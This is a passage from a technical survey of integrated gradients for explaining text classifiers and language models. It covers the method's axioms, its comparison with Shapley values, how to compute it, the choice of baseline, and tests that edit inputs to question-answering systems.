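The answer in the 2017 paper starts from a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004. In the theorem, F(x) is the cost of a project, and each xᵢ is how much one participant demands from it. Friedman considered rules for dividing the cost that are complete and linear and that charge nothing to participants who don't affect it. He proved that every such rule is a path method, or an average of several, using paths along which no coordinate reverses direction. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that path methods are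 the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated. Friedman assumed that costs never fall as demands grow and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and then routes that double back also satisfy the axioms. For F = x₁x₂, one such route goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). It gives scores of −0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. These add up to 1, as they should, but the score for x₁ is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

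Lundstrom and colleagues fixed the result by adding an axiom that rules out such scores. It requires that no score be negative if no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the output. With this axiom, Friedman's conclusion also holds for neural networks, apart from technical exceptions at ties.

Symmetry then narrows the choice among single routes. With F = x₁x₂ again, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input 0.5. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ a third and x₂ two thirds, although the two inputs play identical roles. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in this way that the straight line is the only symmetric route. Lerma and Lucas found a gap here too. The symmetry axiom applies only when two coordinates have the same starting value and the same final value, so a route may bend freely otherwise. They constructed such a route, but acknowledged that it was artificial and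 saw no reason to give up the straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap by also requiring that the scores stay the same when a coordinate's units or zero point change, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. The route must then have the same shape for every input. Among single routes that never turn back, only the straight line satisfies both this condition and symmetry. The uniqueness result therefore holds, but it needs more assumptions than the 2017 paper listed.

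### Comparison with Shapley values

Averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, and the best-known example is the Shapley value. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) compare IG with the Shapley value on F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line (t, 3t), the minimum is always x₁, so IG gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. For the Shapley value, the inputs are switched on one at a time. Switching on the first leaves the output at 0, because the other input is still 0, and switching on the second raises the output by 1. Each input is second in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5. They call a preference for either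 answer somewhat subjective.

In practice, though, IG can be more sensitive than Shapley values to small changes in the input. At (1, 1.01) IG gives everything to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) it gives everything to x₂, while the Shapley values stay at 0.5 each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG scores can be this sensitive when a network contains functions with kinks, such as ReLU or the maximum. If the gradient changes at a limited rate, so do the scores.

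The words in "great film" can come in two orders. If "great" comes first, it adds 1 and "film" adds nothing. If "film" comes first, each word adds 0.5.

| Method | "great" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output lost by zeroing the word alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| IG | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Deleting "film" would not change the output, because "great" alone brings it to its maximum. IG's score of 0.2 for "film" therefore doesn't measure how much the output would fall if the word were deleted.

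Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer an example that favours IG. Let F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value splits the output evenly, while IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁, in proportion to how often each input appears in the product. That seems fair for quantities that can take any value, but it is less convincing for words, which are either in a text or not. The Shapley value depends only on the outputs with each word fully present or fully replaced, while IG also depends on the outputs for partly replaced words, which no text contains.

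The stronger argument for IG over Shapley values is that it needs less computation. An exact Shapley calculation for a 20-word text has to run the model on about a million combinations of words. Sampling a few orders in which to add words takes fewer runs, but each order still needs one run per word. Sundararajan and colleagues also worried that these combinations would look unlike anything in the training data, but for text, that worry applies at least as much to IG's intermediate vectors.

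### What the axioms leave open

The symmetry axiom applies to individual coordinates, so it doesn't determine how the scores of two words should compare. In the "great film" example, the second coordinate of "great" and the first coordinate of "film" both score 0.2 because they are interchangeable: F depends on them only through their sum. In a trained network, swapping one coordinate of a token with another coordinate will nearly always change the output, so the axiom rarely applies.

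Symmetry can also be defined for words. We can give each word a coefficient that moves its vector from the baseline (at 0) to the full embedding (at 1), and treat the model's output as a function of these coefficients. By the chain rule, applying IG to the coefficients gives exactly the word scores obtained by summing over embedding dimensions. Two words therefore have equal scores if swapping the values of their coefficients never changes the output. Near-synonyms such as "great" and "superb" won't generally meet this strict condition.

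Implementation invariance is also limited because it applies only to networks that agree on every array of vectors, including arrays that don't correspond to any text. Let a and c be the fader settings for "great" and "film", and consider a second classifier that computes a + 0.5c − 0.5ac. It gives the same outputs as min(1, s) for all four texts that the two words can make: 0 for neither, 0.5 for "film", 1 for "great" and 1 for both. But its IG scores are 0.75 for "great" and 0.25 for "film", while those of min(1, s) are 0.8 and 0.2. Testing on real texts couldn't distinguish the two classifiers, so the difference in scores comes entirely from their outputs for vectors between words.

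The axioms hold for every baseline, so they provide no basis for choosing one, even though the choice can greatly affect the scores.

### Computing the scores

The procedure for a text model is:

1. Put the model in evaluation mode, so that random dropout doesn't change the output between runs. Choose one output, such as the logit of the predicted class, and keep it for the whole calculation.
2. Run the text through the embedding layer and store the resulting n × d array.
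3. Build a baseline array of the same shape.
4. Compute the intermediate arrays between the two. Interpolate the vectors and never the token numbers. Halfway between "hate" (5223) and a padding token numbered 0 is 2611.5, which isn't a token, and rounding it gives an unrelated one.
5. Feed each intermediate array to the rest of the network, with the attention mask of the original text, and compute the gradient of the chosen output.
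6. Average the gradients, multiply by the difference between the text and the baseline, and sum over the d coordinates of each token.
7. Compare the total with F(x) − F(b), and use more steps if they don't match.

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* applies this procedure to DistilBERT. The model labels one of the example texts, "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", as negative. The baseline replaces ordinary tokens with the padding token and keeps the markers, which therefore score zero. The three example texts, each padded to 256 tokens, produce a 3 × 256 × 768 array of coordinate scores, and summing over the last dimension gives one signed number per token. Since the output is the probability of "negative", words like "dislike" have positive scores and words like "love" have negative ones.

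With DistilBERT, running IG on the lookup table and on the whole embedding block can give different scores for the same text and baseline tokens. If the block only added a position vector to each token's embedding, the position vectors would cancel in x − b. But it also rescales the sum, and a line that is straight before this step is generally not straight after it.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. For a large translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 because its output was highly nonlinear. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, but the software can process many steps in one batch. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, uses 50 steps by default. It places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly. This rule is very accurate for smooth functions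 but loses much of its advantage when the slope changes suddenly, as it does in the "great film" example.

The total can be correct even when the word scores are wrong, because errors in different words can cancel. Percentage error is a poor measure when F(x) and F(b) are nearly equal, because even a tiny absolute error is then a large percentage. The check on the total also can't detect a bad baseline, because any baseline can pass it.

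A mismatch that doesn't shrink as the steps increase usually has a cause other than too few steps. Captum, for instance, calls the model on the original token numbers at every step and replaces the embedding layer's output with the intermediate vectors. For the check, however, it runs the model on the baseline's token numbers. If the model builds its attention mask from the token numbers, the two calculations use different masks, and adding steps won't make the totals agree.

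### Software

Captum 0.9.0 came out on 17 April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum*. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 as the minimum requirements. For language models, Captum has a wrapper, documented in *LLM Attribution Classes*, that applies gradient methods to the log-probability of each generated token and of the whole sequence.

Other libraries offer many of the same features. Seldon's example uses its own library, Alibi, with TensorFlow. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, teaches attribution for text generation with Inseq, which supports model families such as GPT-2, Llama and T5. *Interpreto* (2025) describes a newer library for Hugging Face classifiers and text generators. The library has ten attribution methods and two evaluation metrics, and lets the user choose which unit of text to score.

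Captum's default baseline needs some care because it depends on how IG is run. If the user doesn't supply a baseline, Captum fills in zeros. When IG runs directly on vectors, the baseline is the zero vector. In the version for embedding layers, the zeros are token numbers, which Captum passes through the embedding layer, so the baseline is a text that repeats token 0. That token is padding in BERT's vocabulary but an exclamation mark in GPT-2's.

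## What should stand for an empty text

The baseline determines what the integrated gradients scores add up to, and it can change how the words rank. For images, a black picture is a natural choice because it's a valid input with nothing in it, but text has no obvious equivalent. Bastings and colleagues list as options a zero vector, the average embedding, and the vector of an unknown-word or mask token. Other researchers use padding tokens or real texts.

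The "great film" classifier shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It computes min(1, s), where s is the sum of all the embedding coordinates. The embedding of "great" is (1.5, 0.5) and that of "film" is (0.5, 0). Suppose the padding token's embedding is (0.2, 0). Two padding tokens give s = 0.4, so the baseline output is 0.4. Along the line from the baseline to the text, s = 0.4 + 2.1t, which reaches the ceiling of 1 at t = 0.6/2.1 ≈ 0.286. The coordinates of "great" change by 1.3 and 0.5, so its score is 1.8 × 0.286 ≈ 0.51. The coordinates of "film" change by 0.3 in total, so its score is 0.3 × 0.286 ≈ 0.09.

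| Baseline vector at both positions | Output at baseline | "great" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 2 |

The score for "great" is four times the score for "film" in the first row, six times in the second and two and a half times in the last. With padding at (0.5, 0), the baseline output is already at the ceiling, so the gradient is zero along the whole line and both scores are zero.

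### Two tests for a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed two tests for a baseline in 2017. First, the output at the baseline should be near zero, so that F(x) − F(b) is roughly F(x) and the scores divide up the output itself. Second, the baseline should carry no signal of its own. They show why the first test isn't enough with a picture of a microscope, altered by tiny, carefully designed changes that bring the network's score for "elephant" to zero. This picture passes the first test, but attributions measured from it could reflect its own peculiarities.

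The same thing can happen with text. In the "great film" example, the baseline could have (1, 0) at the first position and (−1, 0) at the second, like a text with one favourable word and one unfavourable word. The two vectors cancel, so the output is 0. "Great" replaces the favourable word and changes the sum by only 1, while "film" replaces the unfavourable word and changes it by 1.5. Multiplying these changes by the average gradient of 0.4 gives "great" a score of 0.4 and "film" a score of 0.6.

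The first test also depends on which output one explains. The 2017 paper assumes an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. With two classes, a baseline that gives "negative" a probability near zero gives "positive" a probability near one, so no baseline can pass the test for both classes. A neutral baseline gives each class a probability of 0.5. The difference between the two logits suits the test better, since it is zero exactly when the classes are equally likely. A single logit near zero means little, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

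A language model's output is usually the log-probability of a word, and a log-probability of zero means certainty, so the test as stated makes no sense for these models. Instead, the probability at the baseline should be a sensible starting point, such as how likely the word would be without the prompt.

### The zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues found that the zero vector worked well for text. They argued that training tends to leave unimportant words with small norms, so the zero vector represents the limit of unimportance. They gave no measurements of norms. Even if unimportant words do have small norms, a network may not treat every short vector as unimportant.

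The link between length and importance is weaker still in BERT, which adds a position vector to each token's embedding and rescales the sum to a standard size. A token with a zero embedding therefore reaches the next layer at full size, with its position vector making up more of it than usual.

Later evidence on the argument is indirect and mixed. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes integrated gradients scores with no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and speculates that a zero baseline doesn't suit word embeddings. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that a zero vector could lie very close to a word with a specific meaning. Both are conjectures about the geometry of embeddings, not measurements. By contrast, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability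 to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four baselines on one model and chose the zero vector. Their result supports using it on that model, but they didn't test whether unimportant words have small norms.

A more basic problem is that integrated gradients from a zero vector, like gradient times input, depends on where the origin of the embedding space is. If we add a fixed vector c to every embedding and subtract it in the next layer, the new network F′(y) = F(y − c) gives the same output for every text as the original.

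In the new network, the line from the zero vector to the text consists of the points t(x + c). The next layer subtracts c from each of them, which gives

t(x + c) − c = −c + t(x − (−c)).

These are the points on the line from −c to x in the old network. The gradients along the two lines are equal, and so are the differences between text and baseline. Hence

IG′(x + c, baseline 0) = IG(x, baseline −c).

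Since c can be any vector, two networks that behave identically on text can give a word very different scores from a zero baseline. With c = (−0.2, 0), the "great film" classifier gives scores of 0.51 and 0.09. With c = (−0.5, 0), both scores are zero. If the baseline instead repeats a token with embedding p, the scores don't depend on c, because the shift moves p to p + c and x to x + c, and the line between the shifted points corresponds to the line from p to x.

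*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. It compared a network that took pixel values from 0 to 1 with a second that took values from −1 to 0 and differed only in its first layer's biases. The two networks made identical predictions, but gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave different scores for each. Integrated gradients from a black image gave the same scores for both, because the baseline shifted with the pixel values, from 0 in the first network to −1 in the second.

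They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it. The checkerboard appeared in the scores even with the black baseline, because they had defined black as one minimum value for all pixels, which couldn't include the pattern. Padding and mask tokens avoid this problem because their embeddings are rows in the same table as the word embeddings, so any vector added to the whole table is added to them too.

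In a text model that adds position vectors to token embeddings, adding a vector c to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves all the sums, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Training usually starts from embeddings scattered around zero, so zero may stay near the center of the trained embeddings, but the predictions are no reason to prefer it.

### Padding tokens and the attention mask

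Padding is an appealing baseline because it fills empty space, but training on masked batches does not teach its embedding to represent absence. The attention mask hides padding from the model, whatever its embedding is. Enguehard argues that an untrained padding vector could be arbitrarily close to some words and far from others. Words close to it would then tend to score low, regardless of their effect on the prediction.

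Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also advise against padding, but for nearly the opposite reason, suggesting that training may change its embedding. Both explanations could be partly right for BERT, which uses the same embedding table to read tokens and to score candidates for a hidden word. Padding is one of the wrong candidates each time BERT predicts a hidden word, so training adjusts its embedding. These adjustments don't teach BERT to read padding as the absence of text.

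The attention mask creates a further difficulty. Suppose the mask hides every position that holds padding in the baseline. There are three ways to handle it along the line to the text:

- Keep those positions hidden throughout. The words then have no influence either, so every gradient at them is zero and there is no change to explain.
- Hide them at the baseline and reveal them afterwards. The output jumps when the mask changes, and the gradients along the line don't include that jump.
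- Use the original text's mask throughout. The model then reads the padding vectors as ordinary tokens.

Researchers generally take the last option, which makes the calculation possible but gives the model an input that its training was designed to avoid. Visible padding can have a large effect. In the Hugging Face example, a single padding token more than doubled a score.

### Mask tokens and unknown words

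Models such as BERT learn to predict hidden words, and the mask token replaces many different words during training. Enguehard argues that its embedding should therefore be about as close to one word as to any other. The model has also learned to handle the mask token as an input. But BERT's training hides only a small share of each text, so the model learns to interpret masks when most of the sentence is still there, which is very different from a baseline made entirely of masks. Sentiment classifiers are also usually trained further on complete texts, without masks.

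Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output at baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline filled with | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

At 25 tokens and above, the mask baseline passes the near-zero test but the padding baseline doesn't. For a single token, the two barely differ. The paper doesn't identify the model or the output that produced these numbers. Some exceed 1, so they can't all be probabilities. If they are single logits, a value near zero doesn't show that the prediction is neutral.

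The table also shows that a baseline has as many tokens as the text it stands in for, so it isn't really an empty text. Any effect of length on the model's output is part of F(b), and no word receives credit for it. Scores for a short review and a long one may therefore start from quite different outputs, even with the same baseline token.

Enguehard tested the mask and padding tokens on film-review classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. In deletion tests, integrated gradients did much better with the mask baseline than with padding. A variant that fades one word at a time and leaves the others intact did about equally well with either baseline. This suggests that the problem comes mainly from filling a whole text with padding, and less from the padding vector itself.

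In older models with a fixed list of whole words, the unknown-word token is another candidate. It replaces rare words in training, so it appears in many contexts. But it still carries information, because an unknown word is more likely to be a name, a technical term or a misspelling than "the" or "and". Models that split rare words into pieces seldom need the token, so they may have learned little about it.

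An unknown-word baseline gives a score of zero to any unknown word in the text, because a token that is the same in the text and the baseline scores zero. This happens even if unfamiliar spellings strongly affect the prediction, as they might in a classifier of abusive comments. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) illustrates the same problem with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is zero, a patient's blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero, although that value would be fatal.

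### Models trained to read an absence

A mask baseline is easier to justify for some newer models. A masked diffusion language model writes text by filling in masks. In training, the share of hidden tokens varies from none to all, so the model regularly sees texts that are mostly or entirely masks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the mask embedding as the integrated gradients baseline for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. They argue that the mask is a learned representation of "no information at this position". Models that write from left to right have no such representation, because their training never teaches them to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing text.

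This is a good argument for the baseline itself, but not for the rest of the line. The model is trained on whole masks and whole words, never on a vector halfway between the two, although Madsen and colleagues describe the line as passing through states that the model was trained on. A mask also indicates that some token belongs at that position. Their paper tracks four measures of interpretability as models grow, but these concern the model's internal concepts and don't test the word scores.

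For existing models that write from left to right, the options are less satisfactory. Enguehard recommends padding where there is no mask token, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector. Some of these models have no padding token either, and for those Jiang and colleagues use the end-of-text token. That token appears often in training, but as a boundary between documents. One could also train a model to handle missing input. Madsen and colleagues point to earlier work that did this by adding masking during fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than training a new model.

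### Four baselines on one model

Aghababaei and colleagues directly compared four ways to represent an empty text. They used BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the setting and pursuit of goals. The score can be positive or negative, so zero is neutral. They kept the start and end markers and replaced the other tokens with the zero vector, the mask token, the padding token or the average embedding. The 4,735 texts included tweets, sentences from film reviews, and sentences from stories about verbal aggression.

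They judged the scores by removing the highest-scored words to see how far the output moved, and by keeping only those words to see how well they preserved the output. They also measured the output at the baseline and the error in the completeness total. They used 300 steps for everything except the error, which they measured at five settings from 50 to 1,000 steps.

| Baseline | Deletion tests | Output at baseline | Error in total |
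|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Among the best | Closest to zero at most lengths | Slightly above the mask |
| Mask token | Worst | Steady across lengths, but further from zero | Lowest |
| Padding token | Among the best | Closer to zero at 10–20 tokens, high for long texts | High |
| Average embedding | Among the best | Similar to padding, highest for long texts | High |

All four baselines did similarly in the deletion tests, though the mask did slightly but consistently worse, and the difference was statistically significant. The error column shows relative errors, which look large whenever the outputs for the text and the baseline are close, even when the absolute errors are small.

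The result conflicts with Enguehard's, where the mask was clearly better than padding. Enguehard also tested RoBERTa, so the architecture alone can't explain the disagreement. The two papers used different tasks and differently trained versions of the model, and either difference could change how the model responds to a text full of masks. A token recommended for one model may therefore not suit another. Finding the output at a candidate baseline takes a single forward pass, so it makes sense to check each candidate at the lengths of the texts one wants to explain. The choice of baseline also matters in tests with planted rules, which a later section covers.

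### Average embeddings and many reference texts

The average embedding is the mean of all the rows in the embedding table. Adding the same vector to every row shifts the average by that vector, just as it shifts each token's embedding. The average is also unlikely to equal the embedding of any word in the text. But a plain average gives a token that almost never occurs the same weight as "the", and weighting tokens by frequency would give a different vector.

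More importantly, a model's output for an average input can differ from the average of its outputs. In the "great film" classifier, a text with s = 0 has an output of 0 and a text with s = 2 has an output of 1, so their average output is 0.5. But the average of their vectors has s = 1 and an output of 1. The prediction for an average embedding can therefore be far from typical.

Expected gradients averages the scores instead. It computes integrated gradients from many reference inputs, usually drawn from the training data, and takes the mean. The scores then add up to

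F(x) − average of F(b) over the references.

This total measures how far the output for this text differs from the output for a typical one. A word that matches one reference scores zero against that reference only. But the method explains a different quantity than a comparison with an empty text does. If a confident classifier labels half of the reference reviews positive, its average probability of "positive" is about 0.5. The word scores in a favourable review then add up to only about 0.5, even if the classifier gives that review a probability of nearly 1.

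In practice, each sample combines a random reference with a random point on the line, so the average settles more slowly than it does with one fixed baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues saw this slower settling with images, and found no baseline that was best overall. References from the training data and random pixels both did well in tests that removed the top-scored pixels. So did a blurred version of the image, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A baseline may therefore score better when it resembles the test's method of deletion, so results call for caution when a test replaces words with the same token that served as the baseline.

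Unlike images of equal size, reference texts vary in length, but the calculation compares each one with the original text position by position. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) truncate long references, pad short ones, and keep the original text's attention mask and positions. The embedding of the text's seventh word then changes gradually into the embedding of whatever is seventh in the reference.

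Achara and colleagues tested how this preparation affects a model that answers multiple-choice questions. The model gives each answer a lower and an upper probability, and they explained the gap between the two, which measures uncertainty from 0 to 1. For four invented medical cases, they compared a question that included a decisive test result with the same question without it. They first lined up the matching passages to make the reference as close to the text as possible.

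| Case | Effect of the test result, both questions processed normally | Effect measured from the prepared reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.479 | +0.003 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 |

In the first case, the test result greatly reduced the model's uncertainty, but the prepared reference made this effect disappear. The scores still added up to the wrong difference, with an error of about 0.00001. Checking completeness therefore can't reveal the problem, but comparing the model's outputs on the reference before and after preparation can. Four cases are too few to show how common such large shifts are, but the comparison takes little compute.

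The same four cases show that a stable ranking doesn't guarantee accurate scores. When Achara and colleagues changed the number of random samples, the order of the tokens hardly changed, with median correlations of at least 0.98 for every type of reference. Yet the median error in the total was 0.014 for the paired question, 0.065 for training questions and 0.643 for a zero baseline. The last error is large for an output that can't exceed 1. An abrupt change in the output near the zero vector could explain it, since a few random points could easily miss such a change.

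### Emptying only part of the input

Many models read more than one thing at once, and a baseline can leave some of it in place. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied systems that answer questions about images, tables and passages of text. Their baseline replaced the question with padding embeddings and kept the image, table or passage. The scores of the question's words therefore add up to

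F(question, image) − F(empty question, image).

Like an unchanged marker, an image that is also in the baseline scores zero, but the model may still use it. The same model can give different scores with different baselines. Suppose its output is qv, where q rises from 0 to 1 as the question appears and v does the same as the image appears. If only the question is missing from the baseline, the question gets the whole score of 1. If only the image is missing, the image gets it. If both are missing, each gets 0.5.

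For the image system, Mudrakarta and colleagues left out every case in which an empty question produced the same top answer. They reasoned that the scores aren't informative when the input and the baseline have the same prediction. But the probability of that answer may still have changed, and the scores would explain the change. Leaving these cases out also removes many in which the question mattered least, so the remaining cases may exaggerate how much the system depends on the question. The excluded cases are probably common, since the system kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when every question was empty.

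A similar decision is whether to keep markers and templates in the empty text. For a translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. These markers indicate where the sentence begins and ends, so removing them would mix the effect of the words with the effect of a malformed input.

Chat models have more of this structure, including markers that show whose turn it is. Without them, a model might continue the user's text instead of answering it, and the logit for "3" would no longer represent a rating. In their study of concreteness ratings, Jiang and colleagues kept the markers, the template and the attention mask. They replaced the user's text with padding and the picture with a black image.

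Their baseline empties the whole question, so "scale" and "concrete" share the credit with "nature", the word that the model had to rate. Another option is to keep the question and the picture and replace only "nature" with a blank. That word would then receive the entire difference between the model's outputs with and without it. Emptying the whole question is better for studying how the request and the picture together led to a rating, while blanking one word is better for studying what that word added.

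## Reading word scores on real models and checking them by editing the input

Word scores are most useful when they predict how a model's output will change if the text changes. Changing a high-scored word should usually move the output more than changing a low-scored one, and researchers can test this by editing real texts and running the model again. But an edit may also change the output simply because it makes the text look odd. A good test therefore needs control edits that look equally odd but should have little effect according to the scores.

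### The 2017 demonstrations

Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to recognise what kind of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Hand-written rules for this task are based on trigger phrases, and the words with high integrated gradients scores mostly matched those rules, such as "how many" for a number. The scores also suggested a new rule, that "total number" calls for a number. They showed an apparent mistake as well, because "charles" acted as a trigger for a yes/no answer in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?"

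The paper didn't test this by editing the question. A good test would add "charles" to questions that call for a number or a date, and check whether the model outputs yes/no for more of them than when other names are added. Replacing "charles" with another name in the original question would be a weaker test, because "did" may be enough to produce the same answer.

The second demonstration used a translation system that turned "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". Most of the score for "Morgen" went to "morning", and most of the score for "und" to "and". A bilingual reader would expect these pairings, but they don't show that the system relied on those words. Ding and colleagues measured agreement with human alignments on a larger scale, but they advise against using such agreement as a benchmark for attribution methods, because a mismatch could come from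 the translation model, the attribution method or an ambiguity in the alignment itself. They suggest tasks with a clearer right answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, tested word scores for translation models by editing the source sentence. They changed the highest-scored words and measured the drop in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On Chinese to English, changing five words chosen by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than changing five random words, and by about 1 point more than changing the words with the highest attention weights.

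One of their edits replaced embeddings with zero vectors. Zero was also their baseline, so this edit may have favoured integrated gradients. But the method also did better when they deleted the words or replaced them with others of the same part of speech. They also compared it with erasure, which zeroes one word at a time and measures the damage. Erasure was better at choosing a single word to change, but integrated gradients was better at choosing two or more. This makes sense, because removing two words together can do much more or much less damage than the sum of removing each alone.

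### Questions about images

In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues edited inputs much more extensively, on three question-answering systems. Their baseline emptied the question but left the rest of the input unchanged, so the scores measured only the question's contribution.

The image system chose from the 3,000 most common answers in its training data and got 61.1% of the test questions right. For one picture, it correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores. "Symmetrical" had a low score, and the answer stayed the same when the researchers changed that word to "spherical", as the low score would suggest. The system also answered "very" to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

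Mudrakarta and colleagues left out questions for which the system gave the same top answer to an empty question. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.70 for the image with an empty question and 0.72 with the full question. By completeness, the word scores add up to only 0.02, so they can't explain why the system said "yes". Mudrakarta and colleagues scaled the colours in their display to the largest score in each question, so a total of 0.02 would look as vivid as a total of 0.70 and could easily mislead readers.

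Leaving these questions out prevents that mistake, but it also hides cases where the question mattered little, and it may distort the list of important words. For instance, if an empty question often produces "yes", many yes/no questions drop out while questions about colour stay in. Reporting the change in probability beside each set of scores would prevent the mistake without discarding any questions.

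To find the words that mattered most overall, the researchers counted how often each word had the top score in a question. They ranked the words by this count, then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question, varying how many they kept. When "color" was the only word kept, the system retained more than half of its original accuracy. The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how".

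The system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no words at all, which makes the result for "color" less striking. Absolute accuracy was about 27% for empty questions and just over 30% with "color", so most of the remaining accuracy came from the image and the system's bias toward certain answers. The test also didn't compare the word list with one of the same length chosen another way, such as by word frequency.

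In experiments for *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), researchers repeatedly removed the least important word from inputs to several models, including one that answers questions about images. The models stayed confident, and sometimes became more confident, even when the remaining words made no sense to people. A model's ability to answer from a fragment therefore doesn't show that it ignored the other words in the full question.

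Mudrakarta and colleagues also replaced the subject of each question with nouns that usually had low scores, such as "copyrights" and "mornings". The system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. That fits the nouns' low scores, but the researchers didn't try the same replacement with high-scored nouns.

### Adding harmless phrases

Their strongest test did include controls. They used generic words with high scores to write phrases that hardly change a question's meaning, then put these phrases in front of every question. The control phrases used words with low scores.

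| Phrase added to the image question | Words in phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 6 | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | 4 | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | 5 | 31.7% |
| All three high-scored phrases combined | – | 19% |
| "tell me" | 2 | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 2 | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | 4 | 49.8% |
| All three controls combined | – | 46.9% |

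The combined rows count a question as wrong if any of the three phrases causes a wrong answer, so the 19% overstates the effect of any one phrase. The controls, however, had the same number of chances to cause a wrong answer.

The controls are shorter on average, and a longer addition may lower accuracy more, whatever its words are. The fairest comparison is between the two four-word phrases. Accuracy is 32.5% with "in not many words" and 49.8% with "answer this for me", a gap of 17 points. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the scores did help to identify harmful words.

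This doesn't show that integrated gradients was needed to find them. Someone who knew that "how many" calls for a number might have guessed that "many" would cause trouble. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose integrated gradients for its axioms and ease of use, and didn't run another attribution method. They also wrote the phrases by hand, so their skill may explain some of the success. A stricter test would have a program build phrases of equal length from the top words of several methods.

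A later study found a much smaller gap between the same phrases. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, computed scores on one model and tried the resulting phrases on two others, using questions that blind people had asked about their photographs. One of these two models had the same design as the 2018 system but different training data. Its accuracy was 48.8% without a phrase, 45.9% with "answer this for me" and 44.5% with "in not many words". The other model's figures were 53%, 46.3% and 42.3%.

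The former control phrase thus did about two-thirds as much harm as the attack phrase on both models. Halbe didn't treat it as a control, because "this" had high scores in the new analysis. But many of the errors were simply questions wrongly labelled unanswerable. On the second model, the share of questions given that label rose from 58% to 83% with "answer this for me" and to 91% with "in not many words". Any unfamiliar opening might have pushed the model towards that label, and Halbe had no low-scored phrases to rule this out.

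### Questions about tables

The second system in the 2018 study, Neural Programmer, turned a question into a short program and ran it on a table. It answered 33.5% of questions correctly. The researchers scored the words separately for each operation in the program, which made the scores easier to interpret than scores for a final answer.

For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the program used the operation "first", which picks the top row, and the word "gold" contributed most to that choice. The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. To test how much the system depended on row order in general, the researchers ran it on tables with altered rows, and accuracy fell to 23%. This is a good independent check because it changes only the table, not the question. It supports their reading of the program but doesn't test the score for "gold".

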